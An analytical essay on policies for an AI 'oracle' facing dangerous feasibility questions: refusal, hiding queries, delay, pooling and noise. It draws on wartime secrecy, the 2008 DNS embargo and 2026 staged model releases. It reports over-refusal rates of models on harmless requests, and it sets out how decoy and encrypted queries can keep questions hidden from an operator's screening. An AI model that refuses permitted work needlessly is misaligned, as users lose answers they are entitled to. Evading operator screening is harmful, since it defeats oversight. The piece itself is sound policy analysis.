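By the end of 1940 American physicists had almost entirely stopped publishing on fission. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, traces this to Gregory Breit's proposal for a censorship committee. Breit wrote to journal editors, who agreed to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee approved the harmless ones for publication and circulated the others privately.

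In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes undergoes fission without an outside trigger, was a lieutenant in the Red Army. According to *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short popular biography from Scientific Russia, he came across recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build one.

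Before this, Flyorov and a colleague had published a discovery that also met with silence. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes the American physicist Herbert York on the recollections of Igor Golovin, who worked with the head of the Soviet project. Golovin thought the lack of any American response to the discovery helped convince the Soviets. This account is third-hand, but it agrees with the story of the journals.

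Flyorov was right, and he had worked it out without any secret information. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, attribute the Kremlin's interest to intelligence reports, which revealed the British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded in June 1941, before Flyorov wrote his letter. The Wilson Center, which publishes documents from the period, says Stalin started a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943 because of both the intelligence and pressure from his own scientists. On either account, Flyorov's letter was at most one influence among several, so the popular story that a lieutenant's deduction launched the Soviet bomb overstates his role.

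His reasoning still exposes a weakness in the simulatable rule. Breit's committee mostly chose what to withhold by subject, so the absence of any one paper revealed little about its contents. But a busy field went quiet within about a year, and that change revealed the secret because it had few innocent explanations.

An oracle's keepers would make the same mistake if they let it answer questions about process X until they learned that X was feasible, and then added X to the list of forbidden subjects. Each refusal would depend only on the question, but the list itself would depend on the answer. The keepers need to finalize the list before the oracle answers its first question. The list also has to be broad, because banning only process X would show people where to look. Banning all of industrial chemistry would avoid this, but it would also stop the oracle from answering many harmless questions.

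### What refusing costs

Keeping the American graphite result secret withheld it from allies as well as enemies. The French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 were committed to heavy water, and the British followed their lead and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice. Weart thinks the American result could have led them to a different approach too.

In the running example, a blanket refusal deprives each honest user of an answer worth 9, but it also removes the 4% chance that the rival succeeds. If there are N honest users and the rival's success would harm everyone else by an amount D, refusing does more good than harm when 0.04 × D is greater than 9 × N, or when D is more than 225 × N. With a hundred honest users, process X would have to be able to do more than 22,500 in damage. This may well be true of a weapon but isn't true of most industrial chemistry, which is why the breadth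 of the list matters so much.

This calculation assumes that the rival learns about feasibility only from the oracle. He might also find out from a spy or from his own experiments, and then a refusal leaves everyone else unprepared. Suppose process X is feasible, the rival has a probability q of finding out elsewhere, and a public yes would lead people to take precautions that halve the damage. If the oracle answers, the rival certainly tries and does half the damage, whereas if it refuses, he tries with probability q and does all of it. Refusing therefore reduces the expected damage only if q is below 50%. If precautions could prevent 90% of the damage, q would have to be below 10%. Refusal is a good policy for dangers that people can't guard against and that rivals are unlikely to discover without the oracle.

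Szilard's plan would have reduced the harm from secrecy by sending manuscripts to cooperating laboratories. An oracle's operators could similarly answer a few vetted defenders and refuse everyone else. But Fermi, Bohr and the French all doubted that manuscripts shared so widely could be kept out of Germany, and a one-word answer is even easier to leak than a manuscript.

Companies that deploy AI models already refuse whole categories of request, and researchers have measured how often this blocks harmless ones. Scale AI's benchmark *FORTRESS* (2025) has 500 requests for dangerous help, on subjects including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, each paired with a harmless request on a similar subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 22% of the harmless requests, the most of any model tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 1.4%, but its answers to the dangerous requests scored 66 out of 100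 for risk, compared with 14 for Claude's.

The rates are far lower in everyday use because few people ask about such things. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that filters against help with such weapons added 0.38 percentage points to the share of ordinary traffic that the model refused. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for a later version.

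Newer models have replaced those in the benchmark, but the contrast between its results and the figures for ordinary traffic is likely to last. Defenders ask mostly about dangerous subjects, so the benchmark is the better guide to what they would experience. Even so, it understates their losses, because it treats refusals of harmless requests as errors, which engineers can hope to reduce. An oracle that follows the simulatable rule refuses every honest question about process X on purpose, because the rival would ask the same question.

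Anthropic's filters examine the model's answers as well as the requests, which lets them pass many requests that merely sound alarming and so keeps the refusal rate down. This makes sense when the danger lies in detailed instructions, since a user who knows that the filter blocked a recipe still doesn't have the recipe. But if a user knows that the filter blocked a yes to a feasibility question, he has learned that the answer is yes. An oracle's operators therefore couldn't rely on filtering answers to reduce needless refusals, and for that reason alone the oracle would probably have a higher refusal rate than today's chatbots.

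A needless refusal by an oracle would also do more harm than one by a chatbot. When a chatbot refuses a question, the user can often find the answer in a textbook or ask a specialist, but people would consult an oracle about process X because nobody else knows the answer.

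## Does hiding which question was asked work?

A yes is useful only to someone who knows the question. An oracle's owner could ask about process X, act on the answer, and let outsiders learn at most that the oracle said yes to something. Hiding the question therefore lets the asker keep an answer that a refusal would have denied to everyone.

### How much a yes to an unknown question gives away

In the standing example, everyone starts by giving each capability a 5% chance of being feasible. Suppose outsiders learn that someone asked one of n equally plausible questions and got a yes. There is a 1 in n chance that the question was about process X, in which case X is feasible. If it was about something else, they have learned nothing about X. Therefore

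P(X is feasible) = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × 0.05 = 0.05 + 0.95/n.

| Number of possible questions | Chance that each capability is feasible, after the yes | Does the rival try? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.0% | No |
| 13 | 12.3% | No |
| 12 | 12.9% | Yes |
| 2 | 52.5% | Yes |
| 1 | 100% | Yes |

With 100 possible questions, the yes barely affects what anyone believes about process X. It takes at least 13 possible questions to keep the probability of every capability below 12.5%, the threshold at which the rival would act. With 13 to 18, the rival would not attempt any of the capabilities, but an honest outsider, whose threshold is 10%, would still find it worth preparing for each one.

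The list would have to be longer for other rivals. If an attempt cost the rival 48 instead of 100, his threshold would be 6%, and the list would need 96 questions. If an attempt still cost 100 but his initial probability had been 12%, the list would need 177 questions.

Later events can also shorten the list. If the asker hires chemists, outsiders can cross off every question that has nothing to do with chemistry. Three clues that each rule out half of the remaining questions reduce 100 to 12 or 13, which is about the point at which the rival starts trying. More yes answers have a similar effect. If outsiders know that someone asked eight of the 100 questions and got a yes to all eight, they can give each capability a 12.6% chance of being feasible.

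### Four audiences

An asker might want to hide the question from the public, rival organisations, her own staff or the oracle's operator (the company that runs it). The public is the easiest to hide it from, because most people will never hear that she consulted an oracle unless she tells them. A rival organisation has a reason to look harder, and may read her job advertisements or bribe a clerk. She can limit how many of her staff know, but whoever acts on a yes has to know what the question was about. The operator normally sees both the question and the answer.

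### Hiding the question from the operator

Computer scientists have studied the operator's case since the 1980s. *On Hiding Information from an Oracle*, by Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian, describes a person A who wants to know f(x) but cannot compute it, and a more powerful party B who will compute f for any input. A wants to scramble x into some y, get f(y) from B, and use it to work out f(x), without letting B recover x.

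The main result of *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990) is that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, someone who asks a single oracle about an NP-hard problem (one of a class of difficult problems) must reveal more about her question than its length. But if she has two oracles that never collude, she can hide her question for any function with a yes-or-no answer.

*Private information retrieval* handles a simpler case, in which a server already holds a table of answers and the user wants to look one up. Chor, Goldreich and colleagues, in *Private Information Retrieval*, which they first presented in 1995, give the example of an investor who wants a share price without revealing which share interests him. If there is only one server and he wants perfect privacy, he can do little better than download the whole table. With two servers that hold identical copies, he can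 do it another way. Suppose the table answers eight yes-or-no questions, and a user wants the answer to question 3:

1. She tosses a coin for each question to choose a random set, say questions 1, 3 and 6, and sends this set to the first server.
2. She sends the second server the same set without question 3. If question 3 had not been in the set, she would have added it.
3. Each server tells her whether the number of yeses in its set is odd or even.
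4. If the two replies differ, the answer to question 3 is yes. If they match, it is no.

Each server receives only a random set, which doesn't reveal which question she cared about. This basic version saves no communication, because describing a set takes as many bits as there are questions. But Chor and colleagues also give a two-server scheme whose communication grows only with the cube root of the table's length.

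The servers must not share what they receive, since the two sets differ only in the question she asked. Chor and colleagues argue that a server's operator would be ruined if caught colluding, like a bank caught in fraud. They advise users who have more to lose than the operator not to rely on this. Those users would include anyone asking about a weapon. A later scheme avoids collusion by using a single server, but it assumes that a certain mathematical problem is too hard for that server to solve.

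None of this keeps feasibility secret from the operator. The servers hold the table, so their staff can read every answer in it, and with a 5% prior a table of a million feasibility questions would contain about 50,000 yeses. All that the user hides is her interest in one of them. Nor does it hide anything from the public, who never saw the messages between her and the servers and will judge by what she does afterwards. (A zero-knowledge proof, like Google's, has the opposite purpose, because it hides the method and reveals feasibility.)

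Having an AI compute directly on an encrypted question would avoid the need for a table. Mai, Gao and colleagues (2026) write in *SharedRequest* that such methods offer strong privacy guarantees but are too slow and expensive for large-scale use.

Hiding questions from the operator also makes them harder to refuse, because the operator cannot read them. Companies that make DNA to order face a similar difficulty. They need to check orders against a list of dangerous sequences, but an order may be a trade secret, and the list could help someone who wants to do harm. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes a working system called SecureDNA that keeps both the order and the list private. The manufacturer's software divides the order into short pieces and scrambles them with the help of separate key servers, which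 never see the unscrambled pieces. A database then compares the scrambled pieces with a scrambled list and reports any match. The key servers limit the number of queries, so nobody can reconstruct the list by testing every possible sequence.

An oracle could use a similar system to refuse forbidden questions without its operator reading them. But SecureDNA looks for exact matches, including to variants that its developers computed in advance. That works for DNA, which has a four-letter alphabet, but people can phrase a question about process X in too many ways to compute in advance.

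### Decoy questions

A less demanding approach is to mix the real question with fake ones. TrackMeNot, a browser extension, does this by sending fake searches to a search engine alongside the user's own. Peddinti and Saxena, in *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, tested it on the search histories of 60 people. They trained standard classifiers on two months of each person's searches, then mixed the third month's searches with TrackMeNot's fake ones. On average, the classifiers identified about 49% of the real searches and mistook 0.02% of the fake ones for real. At those rates, even with a hundred fake searches for every real one, about 96% of the searches the classifiers labeled real would be real.

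The classifiers identified all of some people's searches but less than a tenth of other people's. Decoys therefore have to match the asker's habits. For example, if a health agency has asked about vaccines for years, ninety-nine questions about metallurgy will not hide one about a virus.

A decoy also has to make sense. Mai and colleagues protect a question such as "What are the recommended restaurants in Britain?" by replacing the sensitive word with alternatives. When they chose the alternatives at random, an attacker's classifier scored around 80% at telling real questions from decoys. When they first used a small AI model to discard implausible combinations, it scored at most 63%. The operator charges for the decoys too. Sharing decoys among many users cut the cost by a factor of up to 5.6, but this only works if many people ask the same kind of question at once.

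For feasibility questions, decoys must also be about as likely as the real question to get a yes. Suppose the asker hides a question about process X, which has a 5% chance of a yes, among twelve decoys that each have a 1% chance. If outsiders learn that one of the thirteen was asked and got a yes, there is a 5 in 17 chance that it was the question about X, compared with 1 in 17 for each decoy. The chance that X is feasible rises from 5% to about 33%.

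Good decoys therefore have to ask about realistic dangerous capabilities. If the asker submits twelve of them, each with a 5% chance of being feasible, there is a 46% chance that at least one gets a yes. The operator can then read a dangerous fact that nobody had wanted to know. The asker could avoid this by submitting only the real question and letting outsiders believe it could be any of the thirteen, but then the operator knows which one she asked. Either way, a rival who obtains the list has thirteen promising ideas to investigate.

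The Secure DNA Project proposed a related scheme that puts decoys in the list of hazards instead of among the questions. Some entries would be sequences that look threatening but are not, so a person who discovers that a virus is on the list learns only that someone thought it worth caution. In the standing example, seven of every eight entries would have to be decoys to keep a match from pushing the rival past his threshold. Scientists who study the decoy organisms would then need a certificate before they could order the DNA, so honest users would bear much of the burden.

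### What the asker does next

People ask an oracle about process X because they intend to act on the answer, so after a yes, an honest user starts hiring people, buying equipment and asking someone for money. Flyorov inferred an American bomb project from missing journal articles, and a sudden demand for specialists and materials would be easier to notice than missing articles.

*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) measures a modern form of this leak. Even when an AI research agent runs on the user's own computer, it looks things up online, so someone who monitors its web traffic can infer much of what the user asked. When the agent ran one decoy question alongside the real one, an AI judge's rating of how much had leaked fell by 0.23, but some of the question still leaked. The decoy helped because the agent researched it too, which added a second set of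 traces to the traffic.

To disguise her preparations in the same way, the honest user would have to prepare for the decoys too. After a yes, preparing for process X gains her 180. Preparing for each of the twelve decoys costs 20 and has a 5% chance of bringing in 200, so she loses an average of 10 per decoy and her total gain falls from 180 to 60. If the decoy preparations were shams that cost as much as real ones, she would lose 60 overall.

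Insiders also talk. Wiener, in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, mentions that wartime researchers held discussions that were "quite illegal". He thought a secret that depends on human integrity would never be as safe as one that depends on the difficulty of discovery. If twenty people know the answer and each independently has a 5% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 64%.

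Even without the answer, news that a question was asked creates an attention hazard. The asker can reduce this hazard by routinely asking about many subjects, including ones she does not care about, long before she has a sensitive question.

### One asker gains, everyone else loses

If the question stays hidden among 13 or more, the honest user keeps the whole value of the answer, which was worth 9 to her in advance, and the rival still does not try. Hiding the question is therefore better for her than refusal, but other honest users are no better off than under refusal. If a hundred honest users, including her, could have used the answer, they would lose 900 in total under refusal, and the other ninety-nine would still lose 891 if the question were hidden.

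Hiding the question also keeps other teams from learning that the answer was no. In the earlier search model, a team that starts out 50% confident that a project is feasible spends 40 a year for 6.9 years before giving up if the project cannot succeed. If someone else has already received a no from an oracle and kept it secret, the team wastes about 277.

Such waste occurred during the war, when three secret projects each had to solve the same integral equation from scratch. One of the projects was Wiener's own. He knew that the equation was bound to arise in one of the others, and very little consultation would have told him about the third. He counted the losses as a delay of six months to a year or more and many expensive years of staff time.

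Wiener thought an enemy would have had to make very valuable use of the work to do as much damage as the secrecy did. An enemy would also have missed the illegal conversations needed to evaluate or use the results. This is only one scientist's estimate, and he was arguing against secrecy. It also concerns a mathematical technique that helped everyone who had it. A yes to a question about a weapon could do far more harm in the wrong hands, so the balance might be different.

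Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Trail of Bits found the bugs in Google's proof because it could examine the program. Outsiders can't challenge an oracle's answer to a question they have never heard of. If the oracle is wrong about process X, the asker may spend years preparing for something impossible. If she misuses a correct answer, no legislature or newspaper will know to ask about it.

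The operator benefits most from this secrecy because it can ask the oracle its own questions as often as it likes. If it asks 100 questions like the one about process X, it can expect five yeses. Each would be worth 700 to an operator with the same costs and opportunities as the rival. Because the questions are hidden, nobody else would be preparing for what the operator might do, even if it were irresponsible.

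### The case for secrecy and the case against it

Secrecy gives a responsible asker time to prepare defences before anyone else learns of the threat. SecureDNA's developers are the clearest advocates of this view. The MIT Media Lab objects that current screening needs a public list of potential bioweapons, so adding a new threat gives rogue actors a blueprint and a reason to use it. Baum and colleagues would prefer a system that does not require defenders to "make emerging future threats credible" by publishing them. A scientist who spots a new threat could add it to SecureDNA's list without revealing it to the people who run the database.

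In the previous section's calculation, a public yes led people to take precautions that halved the damage, and the rival had a probability q of finding out by himself. Suppose one agency hears the yes in private and can prevent 30% of the damage on its own. The expected damage is then 0.7q of the full amount, compared with q if the oracle refuses and 0.5 if it answers publicly. Hiding the question beats refusing for any given q, and it beats publishing if q is below about 71%. But the agency's preparations may alert the rival. If they raise q from 40% to 60%, the expected damage is 42% of the full amount, slightly more than the 40% under refusal.

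DNA screening suits secrecy unusually well because a machine can block an order without anybody knowing why. Most other defences require many people to cooperate. Hospitals will not stock a treatment, and builders will not change their designs, unless someone tells them what the danger is. With defences like these, an agency working alone could prevent much less than 30% of the damage.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues against secrecy in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He expects a company to build AI that matches the best human experts at every cognitive task and keep it secret for some months. Only a few dozen people would then check whether the system was safe, and an equally small group would decide which warnings to take seriously. He thinks openness could bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. If the system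 worked as intended, the group would still have unprecedented power, and he expects that even well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse it.

Kokotajlo used to worry that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but he now thinks they will race about as hard as they can regardless. He also expects the Chinese government to learn of the milestones anyway, and points out that the Manhattan Project kept its secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. His proposed compromise would disclose what is feasible but withhold the means. The public would know what the latest systems can do and outside scientists could study them, but terrorists could not get the model itself.

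He accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner, though he thinks project leaders will exaggerate this harm. His argument is strongest when rivals are already convinced the goal is achievable, since a public yes hardly affects what they do. It is weaker for process X, because the rival in the running example is not racing.

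## Do delaying or pooling answers work?

The oracle's keepers could publish the answer to a feasibility question later, when defenders are ready for it, or publish a vaguer answer now, such as "at least one of these ten capabilities is feasible". Either would be less drastic than refusing the question or hiding it.

### What a delay has to achieve

Suppose process X is feasible, defenders need 18 months to prepare for it, and a rival who learns the answer needs 2 months to carry it out. (These figures are invented, like those in the standing example.) If the keepers tell nobody for two years and then publish, the rival is ready 2 months after publication and the defenders 18 months after, the same as if the keepers had published on the first day. The delay gives everyone two more years of safety but leaves the defenders no better prepared.

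For a delay to do more than that, some defenders have to hear the answer at the start, and the rival must not hear it for the next 16 months. If the secret has a 5% chance of leaking each month, the chance that it lasts that long is

0.95^16 ≈ 0.44.

The plan therefore works a little less than half the time, but the delay still helps if the secret leaks early. Just over half of such secrets last 13 months, which gives the defenders at least 15 of the 18 months they need, compared with 2 months under immediate publication.

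The rival's speed matters as much as the defenders'. If he needed a year to carry out process X, the secret would have to last only 6 months, which it would do 74% of the time. Delay therefore works better for a capability that requires a factory than for one that requires only a computer.

The keepers also have to decide how many defenders to tell. Suppose each organisation that knows the answer has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in any month. With ten organisations, the monthly chance of a leak is about 5%, as above. With fifty, it is 22%, and the secret has only a 2% chance of lasting 16 months. Fifty organisations might finish the work faster than ten, but even if they took 6 months and needed secrecy for only 4, the secret would have just a 37% chance of lasting long enough.

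The oracle's keepers have to delay a no for as long as they delay a yes. If they published each no at once and held back each yes, a delay would reveal that the answer was yes, just as a selective refusal would.

### The DNS embargo of 2008

Security researchers routinely delay publication. Someone who finds a software flaw tells the software's makers, gives them time to fix it, and then publishes the details. Babbush and Neven describe this as a compromise between publishing immediately and never publishing, and note that it has become an international standard.

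One unusually well-documented embargo concerned a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into computers' numerical addresses. When one DNS server requests an address from another, it accepts the first reply with the right transaction number, out of about 65,000. An attacker can send forged replies with guessed numbers, but servers store each genuine answer for a while, so attackers used to get few chances. Early in 2008, the researcher Dan Kaminsky realised that an attacker could make a server look up endless nonexistent names, such as 1.example.com and 2.example.com, and get a new chance with each one. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008), some of his test attacks took 10 seconds. A successful attacker could intercept people's email or send them to a fake version of their bank's website.

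Faber (2008), in *Responsible Disclosure*, reconstructed what happened next for CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to such flaws:

- **31 March.** Kaminsky explained the flaw to a small group of experts at Microsoft. CERT then contacted about 150 software makers.
- **8 July.** The makers released a patch simultaneously. Kaminsky announced that DNS had a serious flaw, and asked other researchers not to speculate about the details for 30 days.
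- **21 July.** The details came out, 13 days into the 30.
- **23 July.** Ready-made attack code appeared.
- **30 July.** CERT had confirmation of real attacks.

Kaminsky gave his planned talk on 6 August, by which time most of his audience knew what he was going to explain.

The secret had lasted 14 weeks while only insiders knew that it existed. At the model's invented 5% monthly chance of a leak, a secret would last that long about 85% of the time, so this fits the figure without confirming it. Exposure was evidently much more likely once the public knew there was something to find. Claburn (2008) reports in *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat* that another researcher, Pieter de Boer, worked out the flaw 51 hours after the announcement and kept quiet. Edge (2008) says in *Details of the DNS flaw revealed* that the flaw had gone undetected for around 25 years.

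De Boer's discovery is some of the best evidence that a bare yes can be enough for a skilled person. He did have a clue from the patch, which made servers vary the port they sent each question from. An attacker then had to guess the port too, so anyone who studied the patch could tell that the attack involved guessing. But the experts had chosen this patch partly because it disguised the exact flaw, and researchers had recommended the same precaution years earlier without finding Kaminsky's trick.

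The leak was partly a result of the secrecy. Several prominent researchers suspected Kaminsky was exaggerating to promote his talk, so he explained the flaw to two of them on a conference call, including Thomas Ptacek of Matasano Security. On 21 July another researcher, Halvar Flake, published a guess about the flaw because he thought people needed public discussion to understand the danger. A full explanation then appeared briefly on Matasano's site and confirmed that his guess was close. An oracle's keepers would face the same problem, since defenders who doubt a warning will want to know more before they spend money responding to it.

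System administrators also had to decide whether to install the patch without knowing what it was for. Many complained that they could not weigh the danger against the disruption, and the patch didn't work properly with some corporate firewalls.

Even so, the delay did some good. Among servers tested on Kaminsky's website, the vulnerable share fell from 85% on 8 and 9 July to just over 50% by 25 July. These were not a random sample, but Faber found a similar pattern in network traffic. Among servers that handled home users' requests, the vulnerable share fell from 70% at the start to 47% after the first weekend. Other organisations patched more slowly. Their vulnerable share fell from 62% to about 25% in a month, and then patching more or less stopped. Faber concluded that the planned 30 days would have been long enough, and that the early leak had let attacks begin before people had finished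 patching.

For process X, the difficult step would be putting the defence in place, which for the patch began on 8 July. A small group could write the patch in secret, but administrators had to install it on servers that millions of people depended on, and nobody could reach all those administrators without alerting attackers. Because the experts had finished the patch by then, each administrator needed only hours or days. If the defence against process X required new factories or hospital stocks, the public part of the work could take most of the 18 months.

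### When other people have oracles

The keepers can delay only their own oracle. If a rival can put the question to somebody else's, the secret ends without a leak.

AI companies keep some models closed, running them only on their own computers, and release others as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones since January, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025. This estimate is based on an index that combines many tests of ability.

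In computer security the gap seems to be a little longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the strongest open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2, was 4 to 7 months behind. Earlier open-weight models had been 6 to 10 months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a figure of 6 to 7 months for October 2026.

If an open-weight model could answer the question about process X four months after the keepers' oracle did, defenders would have those four months plus the two that the rival needs. Those six months are a third of the time defenders need. A seven-month lag would give them nine months, or half. The keepers could not extend the delay beyond the lag, however well they guarded the secret.

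These figures come from tests of skills such as coding, mathematics and hacking, so they don't show how soon an open-weight model could judge whether an untried industrial process would work. A rival would also have to think of the question, which could lengthen the lag. But the lag could be shorter than four months if another company's closed model catches up before any open one does. Outsiders reproduced Google's secret circuits in two months.

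### Giving defenders a head start

In 2026 AI companies began to delay access to whole models. On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix their products before attackers had anything similar.

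OpenAI did much the same in May with a security model for vetted defenders (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original group (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By October, Anthropic had reorganised its access into three tiers, with the fewest restrictions for a small group that it vets together with the US government.

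Staged access of this kind withholds the means but discloses feasibility. Anyone who read the April announcement learned that an AI could find such flaws. For flaws that nobody had fixed yet, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details, a short fingerprint from which nobody can recover the original text. When the company later reveals the details, anyone can check that they match. An oracle's keepers could publish a hash of its answer in the same way, to prove afterwards that they had not altered it during the delay. They would have to add a long random number to the answer before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could compute the hashes of "yes" and "no" and see which one matched.

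Unauthorized users shared in the head start almost immediately. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had got into Mythos on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since. One of them was a third-party contractor, according to Fortune (2026). Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the group had the model before CISA, the US government's cyber-defence agency. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of any effect on its systems. Nobody can take back a one-word answer once it leaks, whereas a company can cut off intruders' access to a model after discovering them.

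Some defenders clearly used their time. In its update of 22 May, Anthropic reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using an older model. By July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws. That figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners and doesn't show how many of the flaws were fixed.

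Progress was much slower on open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up. The company said it was still early in the usual 90-day period for repairs, and its count probably missed some fixes.

Six months later the numbers had hardly improved. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws in November and found 37,966 entries, 217 of them marked as fixed. Almost 12,000 entries and 15 fixes had been added in the previous two months. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and is openly sceptical of the project. The ledger is also incomplete, since it leaves out what partners fixed in their own products and VulnCheck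 itself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. Still, a large backlog is hard to dispute. Schneier (2026) had already complained in June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that almost nothing was being patched and that Anthropic would not release the details needed to understand why.

Attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 flaws. VulnCheck thinks this shows that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws in time. Without a comparison group, nobody knows how many attacks the head start prevented.

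The uneven results suggest that defenders benefit from a delay mostly when the people who hear the answer can act on it themselves. Mozilla, for example, could repair its own browser. OpenAI reports that reviewers have marked more than 70,000 findings from its code-scanning tool as fixed, and Anthropic found that companies repaired their own code faster than volunteers handled outsiders' reports. Telling a health agency about process X would achieve little if the precautions depended on thousands of hospitals that the agency was not allowed to tell.

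### One of these ten

Pooling avoids the need for secrecy because everyone gets the same vague answer at the same time. The keepers choose ten capabilities, including process X, and publish only whether at least one is feasible.

In the standing example each capability has a 5% chance of being feasible. If the ten are independent, the chance that at least one is feasible is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40.1%. After the keepers announce that at least one is, the probability for process X is

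0.05 / 0.4013 = 12.46%.

With ten capabilities in the pool, the probability that a given one is feasible is just under the rival's threshold of 12.5%, so attempting any of them would lose him 0.3 on average. The honest user's threshold is 10%, so she prepares and gains 4.9 on average. With nine capabilities, the probability would be 13.5%, and the rival would try. Ten would also be too few if the capabilities were related. In the extreme case, where all ten depend on the same breakthrough, the announcement would reveal that all of them are feasible.

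Unfortunately, the rival can learn from his failures. Suppose he attempts one of the other nine capabilities and fails. Such an attempt succeeds 80% of the time if the capability is feasible, so before the announcement the chance of failure was 1 − 0.05 × 0.8, or 96%. To find the new probability for process X, divide the chance that X is feasible and the attempt fails by the chance that at least one of the ten is feasible and the attempt fails:

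(0.05 × 0.96) / (0.96 − 0.95^10) = 0.048 / 0.3613 = 13.3%.

He is now above his threshold and should try again. Each further failure makes the remaining capabilities look more promising. If he tries each capability at most once and stops at his first success, he makes about six attempts on average, costing 596. He has an 84% chance of winning the 1,000, so he gains about 239 on average. The first attempt loses him a little on average, but it is worth making because of what he learns.

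Pooling doesn't make this rival any less likely to get a capability. If the keepers had published all ten answers separately, his chance of succeeding with at least one capability would have been 1 − 0.96^10, or 33.5%. With the pooled announcement, he hears that something is feasible 40.1% of the time and succeeds in 84% of those cases, which again comes to 33.5%. Pooling does make him pay for more attempts, and it leaves him with one capability at most.

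A longer list of 16 capabilities would stop him, because he would lose money on average even if he searched the whole pool. But the announcement would raise the probability of each capability only to 8.9%, which is below the honest user's threshold, so it would be no use to her.

Other people's results can narrow a pool as well. If a university shows that nine of the ten capabilities are impossible, everyone knows that the tenth is feasible. Overlapping pools are also risky. If the keepers publish two pools of ten that share only process X, and announce that each contains something feasible, the probability that X is feasible rises to 28%.

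### Counts and deliberate mistakes

The keepers could publish how many of the ten capabilities are feasible. If the number is one, each capability has a 10% chance of being feasible, and the rival still loses money on average from a single attempt. If it is two, each has a 20% chance, and he tries at once. The number is two or more about 9% of the time.

The honest user gains nothing from the exact count. At one in ten she breaks even by preparing, and at two or more she comes out ahead, so she may as well prepare whenever the count isn't zero, as she would have after the vaguer announcement. Comparing counts can also reveal individual answers. If the keepers publish a count for ten capabilities and then another for the same ten plus process X, subtracting the first from the second gives the answer about X.

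Another approach is to answer each question separately but make some answers false at random. The idea comes from *Randomized Response* (1965), in which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a way to ask people embarrassing questions. Each person uses a spinner that the interviewer can't see, and its result determines whether they respond to the question or to its opposite. A yes therefore doesn't prove anything about the person who gave it. The interviewer can still estimate the true share of yeses, π, from the observed share, λ, because the proportion of false answers, f, depends only on the spinner:

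π = (λ − f) / (1 − 2f).

If 27% of answers are false and 40% of people say yes, the true share is about 28%.

Suppose the oracle gives a false answer to a fraction f of questions. After it says yes, the probability that process X is feasible is

0.05(1 − f) / [0.05(1 − f) + 0.95f].

This is below 12.5% only if f is greater than 7/26, or about 27%. At that level, seven out of eight yes answers are false, because infeasible capabilities far outnumber feasible ones.

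Warner's method works in surveys because the researcher wants to know about the whole group, and errors about individuals average out. But the honest user wants to know whether process X is feasible, and with a thousand noisy answers about different capabilities she could only estimate how many of them are feasible.

The rival can remove the noise by asking again. If the oracle makes a fresh random choice each time, a second yes raises the probability from 12.5% to 28%. If the rival asks 21 times, the majority answer will be right about 99% of the time. The keepers can prevent this by making the random choice once and always repeating that answer. But they then have to recognise every rewording of the question, and every other question whose answer depends on it, which is as difficult as it is for refusals. A second company's oracle would add its own independent noise, and the rival could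 compare the two oracles' answers.

### The most that a public answer can give

A better-designed message might give the honest user more without tempting the rival, and economists have a method for finding the best one. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow consider someone who decides in advance how their messages will depend on the truth, and an audience that knows the rule. In their best-known example, a prosecutor faces a judge who convicts only if guilt is at least 50% likely. Although 30% of defendants are guilty, the prosecutor can design investigations that lead to convictions in 60% of cases. No investigation could do better, because the judge's probabilities of guilt after the possible findings must average out to the 30% he started with.

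The same constraint applies to the oracle's keepers. Whatever messages they use, the resulting probabilities for process X, weighted by how often each message appears, must average 5%. Suppose they also insist that no message may leave the rival above 12.5%. The limit on what the honest user can gain then follows in four steps:

1. A message that leaves process X at probability p is worth 200p − 20 to her if p is above 10%, and nothing otherwise.
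2. The highest permitted value of p is 12.5%, where the message is worth 5.
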